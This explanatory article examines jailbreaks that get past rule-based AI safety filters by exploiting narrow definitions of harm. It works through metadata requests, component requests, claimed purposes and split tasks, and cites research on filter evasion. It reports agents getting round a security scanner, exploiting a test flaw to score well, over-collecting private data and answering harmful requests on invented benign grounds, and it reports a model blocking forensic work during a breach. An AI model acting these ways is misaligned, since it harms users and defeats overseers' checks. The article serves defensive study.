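# Jailbreaks that exploit narrow definitions of harm in rule-based safety filters

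## Rule-based safety filters and narrow definitions of harm

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a component of an AI system that checks requests, answers or actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Companies put these filters around large language models, the technology behind chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because a model that can help with chemistry homework can often help with making illegal drugs too. A rule-based filter follows written rules, which may be a list of forbidden words, the instructions used to label a classifier's training data, or a page of prose that a second language model uses to classify content. The filter's harm definition is the text or category list that specifies what it must block and what it must allow.

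A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system into doing what its safeguards exist to prevent. Many jailbreaks disguise the request. Others state it openly but use a framing, or description of the task, its purpose or its author, that the filter's rule does not cover. The answer does the same harm as one the filter would have blocked. These jailbreaks work when the rule's definition of harm is narrow, meaning that it omits some requests that lead to the harm it exists to prevent. Such gaps are normal even in careful work. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a filter that reasons from a written "safety constitution", but does not treat that constitution as exhaustive and warns that incomplete or ambiguous policies may still cause failures.

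In a hypothetical case, a company runs an office chatbot that can search the shared drives, and wants to keep staff medical files private. The administrator writes one rule, which blocks any request from someone outside the occupational health team to open a staff medical file unless the purpose is to arrange cover for an absence. Most people would approve this rule.

### Where a filter sits

An input filter checks the request before the model receives it. One advantage, according to *NeuroFilter* (2026), is that it can stop an attack before the system uses any computation on an answer. However, it has to predict what the answer would contain from the request alone. An output filter checks the finished answer directly, but it still has to recognise harmful content that looks legitimate. For agents that run code, according to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in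 Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), output filtering lowers the risk of direct execution but does not account for harm in the meaning of syntactically valid code.

Some systems check both requests and answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter that scores each request for harmfulness and blocks those above an upper threshold. Requests with middling scores go to the model, and the filter then checks the answer. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because an answer that seems harmless on its own can be clearly harmful in light of the request.

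The remaining place for a filter is around the tools of an agent, a model that can open files, run commands or send messages. There, the filter checks each proposed action before it happens. The systems in *guardscope* (2026) include LlamaFirewall and ShieldAgent. LlamaFirewall combines a jailbreak detector, a check on whether the agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and a scan of the code it writes. ShieldAgent extracts verifiable rules from policy documents and evaluates sequences of actions against them. Consumer products now have something similar. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents with rules that the user sets and a separate check before the agent acts.

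Filters built for text do not transfer well to checking an agent's tool calls. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, whose verdict on a command that erases a whole file system will depend on the surrounding text rather than on the command being irreversible. Some checkers do reason about actions, but *ToolSafe* (2026) describes ShieldAgent and a similar system as too slow to run at every tool call. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*: guardrails rely on harm showing up in an individual prompt or response, but an agent can reach a harmful result through steps that each look harmless.

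Whether a filter checks inputs or outputs determines what evidence it has, but does not change its definition of harm. If an office rule covers only medical files, input and output filters that apply it will both pass a sick-leave calendar containing the same diagnoses.

### Kinds of filter and where each gets its definition

The simplest rule-based filters use lists of keywords and patterns. The list defines harm, and software blocks whatever matches it. Such rules are fast and easy to audit, and they are still used around agents' tools. The company Invariant Labs, for example, publishes pattern-matching guardrails for tool calls, and *AgentTrust* notes that their coverage and precision depend on the policy the user supplies. Because these rules match wording, they can misjudge meaning. The Jev experiment used a keyword detector to count the model's refusals, and the detector recorded a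 refusal where the model had answered a question about pineapples joining political parties.

A fixed-category classifier gets its definition at second hand. In the traditional method, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, developers curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a policy and train the classifier on them. The classifier never sees the policy. It infers a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, so the definition in force is whatever the examples taught, and that can be narrower than the policy on paper if the examples resemble each other too closely. Changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Llama Guard is a borderline case. It reads its list of categories along with the text it judges, so an operator can alter the list without retraining, but its developers trained it on particular lists: six harm categories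 for the early version and, for a later one, the 13 hazards of MLCommons, an industry consortium. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) observes that training and evaluation both stayed inside the same set. (Anthropic's classifiers are a relative of the fixed-category kind, with training data that a model generates from a written constitution.)

A policy-conditioned classifier receives the definition of harm as input each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. In Mozilla.ai's documentation, the policy becomes the model's standing instructions and the reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE. *SingGuard* (2026) comes with a default policy of 8 dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 risk types, which an operator can narrow, widen or replace with rules for a particular business.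 With a filter like this, the office administrator could close a gap by editing a sentence in the policy.

Policy-reading classifiers are flexible, but OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples outperform its policy-reading model. In some launches, it also spent as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning. *LPG* (2026) found that guardrails that reason step by step take more than ten times as long to run as faster designs. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that current classifiers still need to get better at applying policies reliably, resolving rules that depend on other rules, and adapting to unfamiliar frameworks. Even a classifier that follows a narrow policy perfectly will still allow everything the policy leaves out.

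Instead of using a separate component, an operator can write the rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the main model receives along with the conversation. The operator's text then defines harm, and the main model has to both apply that definition and help the user.

Finally, developers train the model itself to refuse requests. This is more a disposition of the model than a filter, but it also depends on a definition of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) outlines the main training method, in which human annotators rate the model's outputs and training favours those with good ratings. The definition therefore comes from the annotators' judgments and any guidance they had. OpenAI now teaches its main reasoning models the safety policies directly and trains them to reason about what is safe, an approach it calls deliberative alignment. An office administrator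 who rents such a model cannot edit what it learned.

### The parts of a rule

It helps to take a rule apart, because a request only has to fall outside one part to pass. The administrator's rule breaks down like this:

| Part | In the office rule | A request that falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Object protected | A staff medical file | Asks about the sick-leave calendar, where managers have typed in diagnoses |
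| Operation forbidden | Opening the file | Asks for a summary of the file |
| Person asking | Anyone outside occupational health | Comes from someone who says they work there |
| Stated purpose | Anything except arranging cover | Mentions arranging cover |
| Outcome | Absent from the rule | Any request whose answer tells a colleague about someone's health |

The person and purpose in a rule are hard to verify, because the assistant has only the user's word for them unless it can check a login or a staff list. The exception for arranging cover is a carve-out, an explicit permission for a use that the administrator wants to allow. It helps honest managers, but anyone else can claim to be arranging cover. Object and operation are easier to verify because software can record which file a tool opened. But the people who write rules don't think of every object and operation. A rule about a file's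 content, for instance, may not cover its metadata.

Policies still need the parts that depend on context, because a nurse and a curious colleague may ask for exactly the same file. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) starts from the fact that identical actions can deserve different judgments under different policies, and trains its filters on 10,939 examples whose policies range from a single rule to a hundred.

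Rule-writers often leave out the outcome a rule is meant to prevent because it seems obvious. In the office case, that outcome is a colleague learning about someone's health without a right to know, and a request in any row of the table can lead to it. OpenAI had a similar problem with an agent in 2026, when a model in internal use took steps to get round a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own. The company paused the model's internal deployment, rebuilt its safeguards, and concluded that one must ask not only whether an action is allowed but also "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" That question is harder to answer than whether a file is a medical file, which is presumably why so many rules cover only the file.

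Rules also lose requirements when people shorten them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives an example. A full rule for publishing a report might permit only an aggregate summary and require the removal of personal identifiers, while a shorter version extracted from training examples might require only the redaction of restricted fields before external release. A table of named individuals shared inside the company would satisfy the shorter version but break the full rule. In the study's tests, the full rule still applies even when the guardrail has not received it.

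### Misses and false alarms

A filter can fail by letting through a harmful request, answer or action (a miss, or false negative) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm, or false positive). Anyone judging a filter needs both counts, since a filter that blocks everything has no misses.

The Jev study reports that, in one configuration, the filter blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, at the input stage. It also blocked 181 unsafe prompts and 24 harmless ones from XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model behind the filter refused only three more of the harmless prompts, so most of the false alarms came from the filter.

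The operator of a score-based filter can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, but a badly drawn definition can cause both at once, as the office rule does. It blocks an employee who asks to open her own medical file, because she is outside the occupational health team and isn't arranging cover. Yet it allows her manager's request for a list of the reasons for absence in the sick-leave calendar. A stricter setting on file-opening would block more people like her and still allow the manager's request, so fixing both errors requires changing the definition.

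### Disguised and smuggled requests

Many well-known jailbreaks exploit a filter's failure to detect forbidden content rather than a narrow definition of harm. An attacker may write the request in Morse code or another encoding. He may append a string of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that a computer search has found to make the model comply. Or he may hide instructions in a document that the assistant will later open, which is called prompt injection. The definition of harm may be sound in all of these cases. If the filter's administrator saw the decoded request or the hidden instruction, she would recognise it as something her rule forbids.

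Anthropic found two weaknesses in its first constitutional classifiers. Attackers scattered a harmful question in fragments and had the model reassemble it, or got the model to replace dangerous terms in its answer with innocuous ones. The written rules already covered the content, so Anthropic's remedy was to have the request and answer classified together, which the first classifiers did not do.

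The distinction matters in practice because the remedies hardly overlap. Training a filter on Morse code does not help with the sick-leave calendar, which needs a better rule about health information.

Whether a jailbreak exploits a narrow definition of harm can depend on the filter. Replacing a sensitive word with a synonym exploits a gap in the definition if the filter is a keyword list, because the list is the definition. If the filter is a classifier meant to judge meaning, the synonym only thinly disguises a request that the definition already covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists splitting a harmful task into innocuous pieces among known jailbreaks. In that case, the definition is at fault if it covers only complete answers and not contributions to a harmful result.

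### Early history

Forum and chat-room operators used lists of banned words before language models existed, and users evaded them with misspellings and synonyms. Chatbot developers later added trained classifiers and trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after its release.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the standard early explanation, proposing that safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can understand and answer some requests it never learned to decline, because it learns its abilities from a far larger and more varied body of text than its safety training covers. Wei and colleagues built attacks on each principle and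 tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 prompts from the developers' own safety testing and 317 others. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 in the first set, though any on-topic reply counted as a success and its accuracy was not graded. The researchers doubted that larger models would fix the problem and called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

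Those attacks mostly disguised the request or pressured the model, so the 96% is weak evidence of how often a harmless-looking framing succeeds. Mismatched generalisation is the part that applies to narrow definitions of harm. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restates it as safeguards failing to cover specific unsafe queries. This is nearly the same problem as a narrow definition of harm, except that the gap comes from training rather than a written rule.

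Since 2023, developers have moved to layered systems that combine trained refusals with input and output filters, and to classifiers whose boundaries are set by explicit written rules. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, and in which testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Many current models resist most of the older jailbreaks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though people keep finding new ones.

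## How a request for metadata gets past a rule about content

The administrator in the office example blocked requests to open a staff medical file, but not requests to summarise one. Suppose she now forbids the assistant from disclosing the contents of a staff medical file to anyone outside the occupational health team, and drops the exception for arranging cover. This new rule about content covers opening, summarising, quoting and translating a file.

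A manager then asks the assistant to list the files in the medical folder with their names, dates and sizes. He has no access to the folder, but the assistant does, because occupational health also uses the assistant. He is asking only for metadata, which is data about a file or message, as distinct from its contents.

### How the filter reaches its decision

Suppose the company uses a policy-conditioned classifier and runs it on the request, the tool call and the answer.

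At the request stage, the classifier checks the manager's team. He isn't in occupational health, so the rule applies to him. It also covers the files he mentions, which are staff medical files. But the rule only prohibits disclosing their contents, and he is asking for file names, dates and sizes, which a computer can list from the folder's directory without opening any files. The classifier therefore allows the request.

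The assistant then calls a tool that lists folders. This tool cannot return a file's text, and the log will show that the assistant opened no files, so the classifier allows this call too. Finally, the classifier checks the answer for anything taken from a medical file, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a doctor's note. It finds only a list of files, so the manager gets his answer.

The classifier applied the rule correctly all three times, so a more accurate one would give the same results. A large model might still block the list because it learned in training that medical records are sensitive, but the administrator can't rely on that, since her rule doesn't require it.

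### What the manager learns from the list

Occupational health names each file after the employee and the organisation that sent it, so the manager can see which colleagues have letters from which clinics. The dates suggest when treatment began and whether it is continuing. File sizes reveal less, though a forty-page assessment is easy to tell from a one-page certificate.

A small calculation shows how much a file name can reveal. The company has 200 employees, and 10 of them have a certain condition. One clinic specialises in that condition but also sees patients with other problems.

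| | File from the clinic | No file from the clinic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Does not have it | 4 | 186 | 190 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Before seeing the list, the manager's best estimate of the chance that any one employee has the condition is 10 in 200, or 5%. Eight of the 12 employees with a file from the clinic have the condition, so the estimate for anyone with such a file rises to about 67%.

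This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The probability that an employee with the file has the condition equals the probability that any employee has the condition (5%), times the probability that an employee with the condition has the file (80%), divided by the probability that any employee has the file (6%). The result is again 67%.

Expressing the same result as odds shows where the jump comes from. Before the file name is known, the odds that an employee has the condition are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A file from the clinic is 38 times as common among employees with the condition (80%) as among the rest (about 2.1%), and multiplying the odds by 38 gives 2 to 1. That factor measures how much the file name reveals, and a rule-writer could ask for a rough estimate of it for any piece of metadata.

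The manager also learns about the 188 employees without a file from the clinic. Only 2 of them have the condition, so his estimate for them falls from 5% to about 1%. Four of the twelve people on the list don't have the condition either. If he treats the list as a set of diagnoses, he will suspect those four of an illness they don't have, and they will probably never know he suspects them.

Other columns improve the estimate. Suppose letters from the clinic arrive monthly for six of the eight employees with the condition and for one of the four without it. An employee who gets monthly letters then has a 6 in 7 (86%) chance of having the condition. The manager wouldn't know these figures, but he could guess almost as well by looking up what the clinic treats.

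### The operation and the inference

The administrator's rule forbids disclosing a file's contents, which is a proxy for the harm she wants to prevent. The rule fails whenever something outside the file correlates with something inside it, because someone can then learn about the contents without reading them.

Many details about an employee's medical files are metadata, including how many there are and when occupational health last opened them. The manager can also learn who has a file from refusals alone, if the assistant says it can't share a colleague's medical file when one exists but says it found nothing when none does.

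Adding "or metadata" to the rule would block this request, but it would also stop an IT technician from finding out how much disk space the folder uses, and it would still allow questions about the sick-leave calendar. The more general fix is to base the rule on what the requester could learn, which is the subject of "Writing a definition of harm that covers the outcome".

The manager described his request accurately and may only want to tidy up the shared drive. A filter that checks for signs of deception would find none, and the employees would lose the same amount of privacy whatever his intentions.

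### The same problem in communications law

European judges have been arguing for forty years over the distinction between content and metadata, which goes back to the postal service. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen (2019) explain in *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe* that a state postal company had no right to open letters but had to read the addresses to deliver them. The contents therefore seemed more sensitive.

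Part of *Malone v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1984, concerned "metering", in which a device recorded the numbers dialled on a telephone and the time and length of each call. The British government argued that metering could not interfere with the right to privacy because the Post Office did not listen to any conversations. The office classifier applies much the same logic to the list of files.

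The judges agreed that metering differs from interception, since a telephone company may legitimately keep such records, for instance to charge customers correctly. But they held that the numbers dialled are "an integral element in the communications made by telephone", and that giving them to the police without the subscriber's consent interferes with the right to privacy. They found a violation because English law had no rules on how the authorities could use such disclosures. In a separate opinion, Judge Pettiti wrote that authorities could use metering data to deduce things they were not meant to know, and that processing "neutral" data may reveal as much as processing sensitive data.

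After *Malone*, metadata had legal protection, but less than content. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen note that the court applied a less strict test to metering than to interception and took a similar approach in a later case on phone records. In 2007 the court extended the protection to metadata about email and internet use.

The European Union then relied on the distinction in its Data Retention Directive of 2006, which required telephone and internet access companies to keep metadata on all their customers for between six months and two years, but expressly excluded the content of communications. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck the directive down in 2014 as a "wide-ranging and particularly serious interference" with fundamental rights (*The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid*). Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak quote the central passage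 of the judgment in *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law*. The court said that even though the directive excluded content, the data, taken as a whole, "may allow very precise conclusions" about people's private lives, including their daily habits, where they live, where they go and whom they know. In 2016 it added that a profile of a person built from metadata is "no less sensitive" than the content itself.

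The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about Britain's bulk interception of communications. The judges observed that a message may be encrypted or say nothing of interest, while its metadata show who sent it, from where and on what equipment. In bulk, such data can "paint an intimate picture of a person". The court was therefore not persuaded that collecting metadata in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, and it decided to assess both against the same safeguards, though it allowed that the legal provisions on handling them need not be identical in every respect.

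As of 2019, according to Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen, both courts still treated metadata as normally less sensitive than content. The EU court has held, for example, that mass surveillance of content violates the essence of the right to privacy, which makes a law illegal whatever its benefits. The two scholars think the distinction is getting harder to maintain, partly because it is getting harder to tell metadata from content. Lawyers disagree about whether the subject line of an email is content or metadata, and a web address can show which article someone is reading. File names raise the same problem. If a nurse puts a diagnosis in a file name, the administrator's rule gives the classifier no way to decide whether the name counts as contents.

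### When metadata is harmless

Rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, show that the same metadata can be harmful in one setting and fairly harmless in another. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* recounts that in 2020 the court held that storing everyone's IP addresses seriously interfered with privacy, because the addresses could be used to trace a person's complete path across the web. In 2024 the court ruled in a French case that the interference need not be serious if the law requires a "genuinely watertight separation" between categories of data, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* points out that someone who combines IP addresses with traffic or location data could draw those conclusions.

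By the same test, a list of files is harmless if seeing it doesn't change the manager's estimate of any employee's health. Suppose the letters came from a general health provider instead of a specialist clinic, and that 8 of the 10 employees with the condition had one, as did 152 of the other 190. Of the 160 employees with a letter, 8 would have the condition. That is 5%, the same as the manager's estimate before he saw the list. The existence of a health questionnaire also reveals nothing if every employee fills one in on the first day.

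Metadata can also be harmless because nobody can connect it to a person. The technician planning storage needs only the folder's total size, not names. Totals for small groups are riskier. If a team has two members and its file count goes up by one in a week when one of them is away, the manager knows whose file is new.

Replacing the names with random numbers helps only if the manager can't match the numbers to people. A date may be enough. If a numbered file appears on the day a colleague starts sick leave, the manager can tell whose it is. Whether the list is harmless depends on what else the requester can see, and a classifier that looks at one request at a time doesn't have that information. The administrator has it or can get it, so she has good reason to decide in advance what people may list.

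### What an agent acquires along the way

The manager received only the list they asked for. But an agent that chooses its own tool calls may collect much more than the user asked for, and a rule about disclosure won't apply until some of it appears in an answer. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that audits what agents acquire as well as what they say.

The study uses 1,182 cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and human resources. In each case, an agent with eight tools carries out an ordinary task on invented records in at most six steps. The researchers decided beforehand what data the task required, counting an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Every case can be completed with only that data. They then looked for seven kinds of excess, such as opening an unrelated file, loading years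 of records when the user asked about today, or requesting every field of a record when only two were needed. In one healthcare case, the user wants a patient's glucose level and current medication. The agent also opens a staff roster in the same folder and learns that a doctor is on medical leave with a herniated disc.

The main measure is the content exposure rate, the share of cases in which a tool returned personal data from outside the minimum. An agent that refused everything would score a perfect zero, so the researchers also report how many tasks each agent completed. After each task, they turned off the tools and asked the agent a pointed question about a sensitive fact. The probe leakage rate is the share of cases in which the agent revealed that fact. The results here cover six of the ten agents they tested.

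| Agent | Tasks completed | Content exposure | Probe leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% |

All ten agents acquired data they didn't need. Agents that completed more tasks generally acquired more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.82, though GPT-5.1 acquired far less than Claude Sonnet 4 at a similar level of completion. The probe leakage rate is harder to interpret because it doesn't simply measure how much of the acquired data leaks out. In an average of 13% of cases, an agent disclosed a sensitive fact even though the researchers had detected no excess acquisition.

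The cases closest to the clinic example involve inference. A customer-service agent has to report a shopper's loyalty points and delivery status, but it also retrieves a list of purchases that includes prenatal vitamins and maternity clothes. There is no record of a pregnancy. Zhang and colleagues count the purchases as the excess acquisition and the conclusion that she is probably pregnant as the disclosure. Probe leakage for this group averaged 53% across the ten agents, the highest of the seven groups, compared with 9% for the lowest.

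Even so, the benchmark keeps a version of the distinction between content and metadata. In its cases about confidential files, an agent acquires a file only by opening it, not by listing it or viewing its properties. This makes scoring clear-cut, but an agent that gave the manager his list would pass.

These results suggest that an operator who reads only an agent's answers will miss much of what it has collected. In 6.6% of all cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acquired excess data and disclosed none of it, either in its answer or under questioning. The rates don't measure how often someone can get past a filter by asking for metadata, because the benchmark includes no filters or malicious users. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

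Content exposure fell somewhat when the researchers added an instruction that named protected categories, such as health records, and told the agent to refuse requests to confirm them for a named person. It fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than half of the original exposure remained in each of the five models that received the instruction.

Confidentiality labels inside the data did not reliably help either. Seven of the ten agents had higher exposure, higher probe leakage or both on labelled cases than on the rest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that labels make leakage worse, but 44 labelled cases are too few to establish this, especially since the labelled and unlabelled cases differed in other ways. Their advice to restrict what the tools can return, so that unneeded data never reaches the agent, is better supported. The section "Checking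 answers, conversations and actions" covers how to do this.

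## Other harmless-looking framings and how often filters miss them

Asking for metadata is only one way to fall outside a rule. A tester can find others by checking, for each part of the rule, whether a request could avoid that part and still lead to the harm.

Managers in the office have complained that they can't plan around absences, so the administrator has restored the exception for arranging cover. Her rule now forbids the assistant from disclosing the contents of a staff medical file to anyone except the occupational health team and managers who are arranging cover. A filter that checks only the wording of each request could allow everything in this table.

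| Framing | Part of the rule it falls outside | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted operation on harmful material | Operation | A manager asks the assistant to read the medical files and score each team member's risk of long absence from 1 to 5 |
| A component in place of the whole | Object | He asks for the table that matches case numbers to employees |
| A legitimate purpose | Purpose | He says he is arranging cover |
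| A claim of permission | Person | An employee says she is standing in for the occupational health nurse |
| A request that never names the harm | Outcome, which the request doesn't mention | A manager asks who on the team might struggle with a heavy month |
| A task split into harmless steps | Outcome, which no single request reaches | He asks for a colleague's taxi receipts, then what is at the address, then what that clinic treats |

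Real attackers use much the same framings. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report from Cisco's security research group, Talos, draws on prompts that hackers typed into AI coding tools and accidentally left exposed online. The hackers claimed to own the systems they were attacking, or said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. They also split up risky tasks, and some used neutral wording. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. The report gives no success rates, and hackers who leave their logs exposed may not be typical, so it is better evidence of which framings people use than of how often those framings work.

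A list of framings may also help a filter. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students try to jailbreak a small Italian language model and sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations by technique. Presenting the request as research or something similarly innocent was the most common technique among those that students used on their own, and the only one to appear in a successful attack on each of the nine tasks. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful conversations, it recognised 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when its instructions included the list of techniques. All 91 were jailbreaks, so the test did not measure whether the list also made GPT-5 flag more innocent conversations.

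### Permitted operations on harmful material

The manager who asks for scores from 1 to 5 receives no text from any file. A filter that compares the answer with the files will find no match, but anyone who scores a 5 has lost some privacy all the same. Sorting, ranking and repairing files can have the same effect. (Repair is also the operation in the "fix this code" case, which has its own section.)

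The harmful material may also come from the user. Suppose the manager finds a colleague's hospital letter, written in Polish, on the printer and pastes it into the assistant for translation. The assistant discloses nothing from the medical folder, and translation is an ordinary part of the work the company bought it to do.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* that whether a model will process harmful text depends on the task. They asked two of Meta's Llama 2 models to perform routine language tasks on 6,985 harmful documents. The models summarised the documents most often and translated them least often. On a sample of 100 documents, Google's Gemini summarised 28 and translated 4. Asking for a summary first made translation more likely, and raised the share of documents the smaller Llama model translated from about 8% to 29%. The researchers suspected that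 developers train models to be helpful on many kinds of task but train them for safety mostly on question answering.

In a larger study from March 2026, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine harmless tasks and ran every combination on nine models. Translation led to harmful responses most often, for 51.2% of the texts on average, compared with 40.0% for summarisation and 31.9% for polishing the prose. When the task took only its topic from the text, the average was 7.1%.

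Differences in scoring may partly explain the change in order. Fu and colleagues counted whether the model did the task at all, whereas Chu and colleagues counted whether the output was harmful. A summary can leave out the most harmful parts of the original, which a translation keeps. The two studies also tested mostly different models.

Newer models weren't reliably safer. Averaged over the nine tasks, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) gave harmful responses 35.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Meta's Llama 3 had the lowest rate, at 4.3%.

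How bad these figures are depends on whether a model should refuse such work. Chu and colleagues think it should, and cite a professional code that requires human translators to turn down material that could harm the public. That standard seems too strict in some cases. Someone who receives a threat in a language she can't read has a good reason to want it translated, and so do the police.

The models could usually recognise the material when told to check for it. In a smaller test with 94 hateful texts and six models, the researchers instructed each model to do a safety check before translating. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates were all below 5%.

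Chu and colleagues also put separate filters in front of the models, again using the 94 hateful texts and the translation task. They then repeated the test with each text placed among ordinary news passages, and tried having the filter read that longer input in pieces of up to 300 words. With GPT-5.2 as the translator, these are the shares of texts that ended in a harmful translation:

| Filter | Harmful text alone | Among news passages | Among news passages, checked in pieces |
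|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

The first column shows that giving the filters a harmless task was not enough to get material past them, because they check the material whatever the user wants done with it. In the second column, the filters missed hateful text in a longer document even though their definitions covered it. Because this was a failure of detection, widening the definitions would not have helped, but checking the document in pieces did.

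The researchers had used OpenAI's filter to select the harmful texts, which gave it an advantage in this comparison and nearly guaranteed its perfect score in the first column.

### A component in place of the whole

Suppose occupational health publishes an annual report that lists cases by number, without names. A manager who has read it asks only for the table that matches case numbers to employees. That table contains no health information, so a filter that looks for health information will let it through.

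Rules tend to describe the finished product they are meant to block, such as a medical file or a working weapon, so someone who already has most of it can ask for just the missing piece. In one set of logs that Cisco Talos examined, an operator supplied a malicious instruction and asked the model only to build the spreadsheet file that would carry it, which the operator could not easily have done alone. The evidence was mixed on whether the operator was an authorised security tester.

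It is hard to write rules about components because most of them have innocent uses. The payroll department, for example, may need the table of case numbers every month. As with metadata, the danger depends on what else the requester has, and filters rarely have that information.

### A legitimate purpose

Any manager can use the exception by saying he is arranging cover, but removing such exceptions hinders legitimate work. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos says models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

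In one example from the attackers' logs, an operator asked for software to flood websites with traffic and said it was for testing the defences of home networks. After some questions, the model built the basic tool. It began to resist only later, probably because the operator was by then connecting large numbers of hijacked devices. The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and still had the tool after the model began refusing.

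A change of purpose can also affect what an agent treats as part of its job. In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) ran about 10,000 trials in which an agent had to write a short program that passed a set of tests. The testing software had a deliberate flaw that let an override file produce a perfect score. Every agent had explicit instructions to respect all rules and access policies. The 37 versions of the instructions differed only in one sentence of encouragement, and Mouzouni ran most of them about 50 times on each model.

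When that sentence presented the work as a puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to exploit the flaw in 38–40% of runs, up from 0–2% with neutral instructions. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 20% of runs. OpenAI's o4-mini never did so in the puzzle version, but it did in 14% of runs when the sentence described a hacking contest. GPT-4.1 never tried to exploit the flaw in 1,850 runs covering all 37 versions.

Mouzouni argues that the agents still applied the rule, but the puzzle framing changed what they saw as a violation. Finding hidden things counts as success in a puzzle, so using the override file no longer looked like breaking the rule. This seems plausible, especially since the rule was so general that the agents had to work out what it prohibited. GPT-4.1's result is harder to interpret because the model never looked outside its task folder. It may just tend to stay in the folder it is given, which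 would be less reassuring than a better understanding of the rule.

Appeals to a good cause, such as improving security, had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4, and neither did bonuses or deadlines. But with only 50 runs per version, the experiment would probably have missed a true exploitation rate of 5%. GPT-5-mini tried to exploit the flaw in 8% of runs of one good-cause version.

Respectable purposes worked well in the hackers' logs because the hackers asked for harmful work directly, and a good purpose gave the model less reason to refuse. Mouzouni's agents, by contrast, were not asked to exploit anything, and being told that security matters gave them little reason to look for a flaw. Testing a purpose therefore means trying it both with a direct request and with a task that allows harm without asking for it.

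### Purposes that the model supplies itself

Sometimes the user gives no purpose for a request, and the model invents one. In October 2025, two teams described this in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmful requests, and checked whether the written reasoning identified the danger. Often it did, and the model answered anyway. This happened in 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers. Across five models, the reasoning reinterpreted the request as benign in 37–41% of these cases, for instance by supposing that the user might be a student. In another 57–59%, the model answered and added a warning, as though the warning made the answer safe.

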